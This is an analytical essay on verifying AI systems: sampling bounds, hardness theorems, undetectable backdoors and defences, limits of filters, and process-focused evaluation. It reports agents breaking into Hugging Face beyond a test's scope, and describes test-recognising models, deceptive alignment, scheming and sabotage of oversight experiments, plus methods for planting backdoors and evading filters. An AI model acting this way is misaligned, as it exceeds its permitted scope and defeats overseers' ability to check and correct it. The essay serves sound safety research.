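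Such a proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the right model makes an arithmetic mistake, the provider can still prove that the answer came from that model.

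## From checked answers to trust in the system that produced them

Whether an answer is right and whether the model that gave it will behave well are separate questions. Checking an answer supports only the claim that the model was right on one input. The sixth premise of the argument from easy checking depends on a broader claim, that the system will behave well on every input it might receive, including those nobody has tried.

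### When checking can replace trust

An overseer can sometimes rely on a system's answers without trusting the system. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so nobody had to assess Claude to certify the Riemann proof. A company could also safely get common divisors from a self-proving model it distrusts, as long as a program checks each answer's certificate before anyone uses the answer.

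This works because the model affects the world only through its answers, and because each answer is completely checked before it is used. Agents with internet access also affect the world while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's note that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Checking only the agents' final answers would have missed the break-in, whether or not those answers were right.

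The overseer could treat each action as an answer and check it before the agent carries it out. That is practical for a command that deletes a file, but less so for an email, whose effects depend on what its readers do next.

An answer that passes every test can still have side effects. In one of Großmann's examples, a model must build a secure chat application without attacking any software. It has information about an undiscovered flaw in a widely used encryption library, so it uses an unusual workaround to avoid the faulty function. The application is secure, but anyone who studies the workaround may learn where the flaw is.

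Separate checks can also miss a problem that arises only when errors combine. *CAGE* (2026) proves this for agents that act on uncertain information from software tools. Suppose an agent may refund up to $100 to a premium customer and $70 to an ordinary one. A tool reports that a premium customer is owed $60, but the customer type may be wrong, and the amount may be off by up to $20. If only the amount is wrong, the refund is at most $80, which is within the premium limit. If only the customer type is wrong, the $60 refund is within the ordinary limit. Both checks pass, but if both errors occur, the agent could pay $80 to an ordinary customer, which exceeds the $70 limit.

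Better checks can fix the refund example, but they don't help when a system gives more answers than anyone can check. The overseer then has to check a sample and rely on the system for the rest.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 independent inputs, drawn at random from the kind it will receive in use, and it handles all of them correctly. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

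(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for doses of medicine.

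Confirming a lower failure rate takes far more tests. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that society will demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from the most powerful systems. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days. Testers would need about three billion clean tests to support a claim that the rate is that low, and one person judging a test every second without a break would take 95 years. The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean tests give a bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate.

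The calculation fails if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model always fails on contracts written in Welsh, and one contract in 10,000 is in Welsh when the testers draw their sample. There is a 74% chance that none of their 3,000 tests includes one. If the model is later used in Wales, where 5% of contracts are in Welsh, it will fail about 50,000 times in a million uses. Testers can allow for such changes if they know how large the changes are. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate rises to at most k times the original bound. Here k is 500, so the new bound is 50%.

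A system that recognises tests is a worse problem, because it can behave well in every test and badly in use. More tests of the same kind then provide no evidence about how it will behave in use. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that some good scores partly reflect familiarity with testing.

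An overseer can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of real answers, chosen only after the system has given them. But the overseer then finds failures only after they have happened, and 3,000 audits that find no failures still give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

A low failure rate also gives little assurance if someone can find the failures and repeat them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 because that prompt contains an unusual phrase, a user who knows the phrase can make it fail every time. To rule out such failures, an overseer needs an argument that covers every input.

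### The worst input and the worst system

Several theorems that appear to rule out such an argument are about the system that is hardest to verify. A developer needs to verify only one system, which need not be among the hardest. The developer does have to consider the worst input that system might receive, because an attacker may choose the inputs.

Neural networks are a good example. Many consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network can represent a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the score

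1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

is 1 if the clause "x or y or z" holds and 0 if it doesn't. For "not x", replace x with 1 − x. A network that adds up the scores of 400 clauses can output 400 only if some assignment satisfies them all. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) So a fast method that could always determine whether a ReLU network's output ever reaches a given limit would also solve Satisfiability.

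Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method works for every network. Some methods could still work on many networks, just as existing solvers handle many enormous formulas. Most language models are transformers, and Großmann also cites a result that checking simple properties of one theoretical type of transformer requires exponential memory in the worst case.

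The obstacle is more severe for programs with no limit on time or memory. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it. The proof uses the halting problem. To find out whether program x halts, one could build a new program that runs x and, if x finishes, sends customer data to a stranger. The new program is safe only if x runs forever. A method that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

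Developers can respond to these theorems in three ways. They can choose what they build, so they don't need a method that works for every possible program. They can let their verifier answer "don't know", then change the design and try again. And they can require a proof along with the system or its outputs, like the one using the loop invariant for the division program, which covers infinitely many inputs.

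These replies show that the theorems don't rule out a verified system, but they don't show that anyone can build a useful one. Developers choose a large language model's architecture, data and training method, but training sets its billions of parameters. A verifier might return "don't know" for every model that people want to use.

Certificates may also be unavailable where people most need them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to certify how sensitive a model's internal representation of a text is to edits. The certificate is sound, but it requires a condition that held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries. An overseer who insisted on the certificate would have to reject most of those queries or check them another way.

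### Preprints that call alignment unverifiable

Some recent papers draw much broader conclusions from these theorems. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify general AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can verify any one fixed, finite system. The obstacle for such a system is therefore the amount of work rather than undecidability. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens, so exhaustive search is impractical.

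Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself may become any of infinitely many others. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether modifying it by a fixed rule will change its safety status. It concludes that even someone who knows the current program is safe can't determine in general whether the next version will be.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a safe program must produce some output, and the rule replaces every program with one that runs forever and produces none. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, but anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the next one won't be. Only the current program's safety is undecidable. The conclusion is true for some other rules, but developers can bar a system from using them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem doesn't apply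 if developers restrict the permitted changes enough, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve itself.

The same paper argues that overseeing AI with AI leads to an endless regress, because an overseer weaker than the system can be fooled, and one that is equally general needs an overseer of its own. The claim about weaker overseers assumes that they judge a system by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, fixed in advance. A system could fool such an overseer by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all others. But an overseer can also check a proof about the system's code, and a proof checker can be far simpler than whatever wrote the proof. Getting such a proof for a large model is difficult, but that is a practical problem outside the regress argument.

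Yao goes further in *The Alignment Trap*, whose abstract describes AI alignment as resting on "a fundamental logical contradiction", though a later section says its results are "not a declaration of impossibility". The alleged contradiction is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet making a model safe would require examples that cover all those rules. By the same argument, no model could reliably recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. But models can generalise from incomplete examples, and how well they do so about safety is an empirical question.

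One of Yao's theorems is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which is plausible for the same reason as the ReLU result. The abstract extends this to "non-zero error tolerances", but the theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest possible non-zero error rate, so a system that meets one makes no errors at all. For a formula with 100 variables and equally likely assignments, that lowest rate is about 10⁻³⁰, so the theorem doesn't apply to Yao's own target of one failure in a billion. Testers could check that target statistically with about three billion samples.

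Yao also claims that safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, meaning that a random choice would almost surely miss them. Yao argues that a tiny change can make any safe setting unsafe, so no region consists entirely of safe settings. But a set can meet that condition and still include almost everything. Every irrational number between 0 and 1 has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a random number in that range is almost surely irrational. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that random choice would almost surely find none. Developers also don't choose parameters at random.

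Yao has a good reason to care about the worst case, because a capable system with bad aims might look for situations in which its safeguards fail. Wentworth's side gave the same reason. But it concerns the worst input to a system, and doesn't show that every capable system is as hard to verify as the hardest one.

Großmann's title also claims more than the argument supports, but the text acknowledges that the hardness results are worst-case and that developers may be able to solve narrow alignment problems. Its point that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses doesn't depend on complexity theory, and the sampling bound supports it.

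### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Hardness results matter more when an adversary builds the system, because the adversary can choose one that is hard to verify. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank measures the model's accuracy on a sample of applications and finds nothing wrong. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval.

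Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions:

- Someone can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient tester who can only submit inputs will find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.
- For certain simple types of network, even a tester who can read every parameter and all the training data can't efficiently tell whether there is a backdoor.

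The second result is more striking, and it is the basis for Leike's warning about controlling the random numbers used in training. But its proof covers only those simple types, so it doesn't show that someone could do the same to a large language model. Both results also require a malicious trainer, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor.

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed procedure correctly. This requires much more computation and works only if the customer already knows what procedure to ask for. A customer who also needs the company's expertise has less protection. Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor. Adding random noise to inputs can neutralise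 one, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender, who examines each input as it arrives and decides whether it triggers a backdoor, rather than judging the whole model. The attacker has to make the backdoor work for a trigger chosen at random, and the backdoor may change the model's answers on only a tiny share of other inputs. In one defence, the defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. The trigger is so rare that this training data almost certainly doesn't include it. Most of the new models therefore give the normal answer when the trigger arrives, and the defender can detect it because the suspect model's answer is different.

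This defence is efficient whenever there is an efficient way to learn models of the given type. For general circuits, which can compute almost anything a practical program can, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. But decision trees have a simple defence that needs no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives an answer at the end of the branch. Suppose each question tests a different random bit. In a tree with a million branches, fewer than one random input in a million will reach a branch with 40 or more questions. A backdoor that affects extremely few inputs will almost always involve such a branch, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one.

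Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates during training but stops when it detects that training is over. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. New models trained in a similar way might learn the same deception, which would defeat the defence based on retraining. But developers, unlike a bank buying a finished model, can inspect the whole training process. Even in the proof for general circuits, a defender with a secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger.

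Whether a defender can detect a backdoor's triggers also depends on how the attacker installed it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If such training teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn, both the attack and this defence fail. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

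The proof assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, has full access to the model and has labelled examples of triggers. Getting those examples may be the hardest part in practice. Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the result about undetectable backdoors, because the attackers in that result control the random numbers or the parameters directly.

### What filters can't catch

If nobody can verify a model, a company might put filters around it. A prompt filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, and an output filter blocks dangerous answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that both kinds can fail.

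For prompts, they show that someone can construct a model and harmful requests that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof hides the requests using puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, so the model has enough time to uncover them but the filter doesn't. The result assumes that the filter can't see inside the model and must let most innocent prompts through. If the model and the attacker share a secret, the result holds for any polynomial-time filter.

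According to the theorem on outputs, for some models and some standards of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. So the theorem matters much more for answers like a complex business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee than for a refund that exceeds a fixed limit.

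Ball and colleagues prove that no filtering method works for every possible model, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. They concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, someone stole over $60 million through programs on the Ethereum network by exploiting a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. Such precedents are a good reason not to rely on filters alone, especially with a model from an untrusted source.

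A company can avoid the theorems by giving up some completeness. It can accept only prompts in a restricted format, as websites do with Markdown, or only outputs that come with a checkable proof.

Combining filters with ordinary safety training also leaves a gap. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies training that makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. If someone keeps trying, the model will eventually produce a harmful answer, which the filter then has to catch.

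### Evidence about the process

An overseer who can neither check every output nor prove that the system is safe has to rely on evidence about how the system came to produce its answers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, someone reading a string theory textbook written by professors can check its equations, but can also consider the professors' training, their previous books and whether they had any reason to mislead. Most real evaluations combine both approaches.

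Carlsmith thinks this affects comparisons between human and AI researchers. People who review a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to do it well. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, so the same paper would need a more thorough review if an AI system wrote it.

Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation of AI systems as a question about generalisation, namely whether a system that does well where people can check its answers will also do well where they can't. The sampling bound doesn't help, because the tests and the intended use involve different kinds of input. An overseer needs a reason to think that the system handles both the same way.

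One way researchers could gather evidence is to train a model on problems they can check, predict how it will behave on another kind of problem, and compare the prediction with answers they had held back. If such predictions succeed across many models and subjects, they give some support to a prediction about a subject where nobody has the answers, though less if that subject differs from all those in the experiments.

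The other source is transparency, which means examining a model's internal workings. This might show why a model gave good answers, which a clean test record does not. If researchers could identify the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that it is no longer in training, they could look for that mechanism in other models or watch for it while a model is in use. Christiano and colleagues hope for defences of this kind because such defences don't depend on retraining, but say there are few examples so far. One is the depth check for decision trees, but large language models are much harder to interpret.

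Both kinds of evidence are weaker if a system is scheming, which means deliberately hiding its aims to gain power. It could behave well in experiments because it expects people to use the results to decide how much freedom to give it. Carlsmith adds that some systems might be able to manipulate their internal states and so mislead transparency tools as well. He therefore regards detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of process-focused evaluation.

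Carlsmith would start by automating alignment research that people can test through experiments. He expects this research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, where scientists have a good record of telling good work from bad. AI systems could then run many more experiments on oversight and transparency, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual work, which is harder to judge. A scheming system might sabotage those experiments, so people would have to repeat the important ones without its help.
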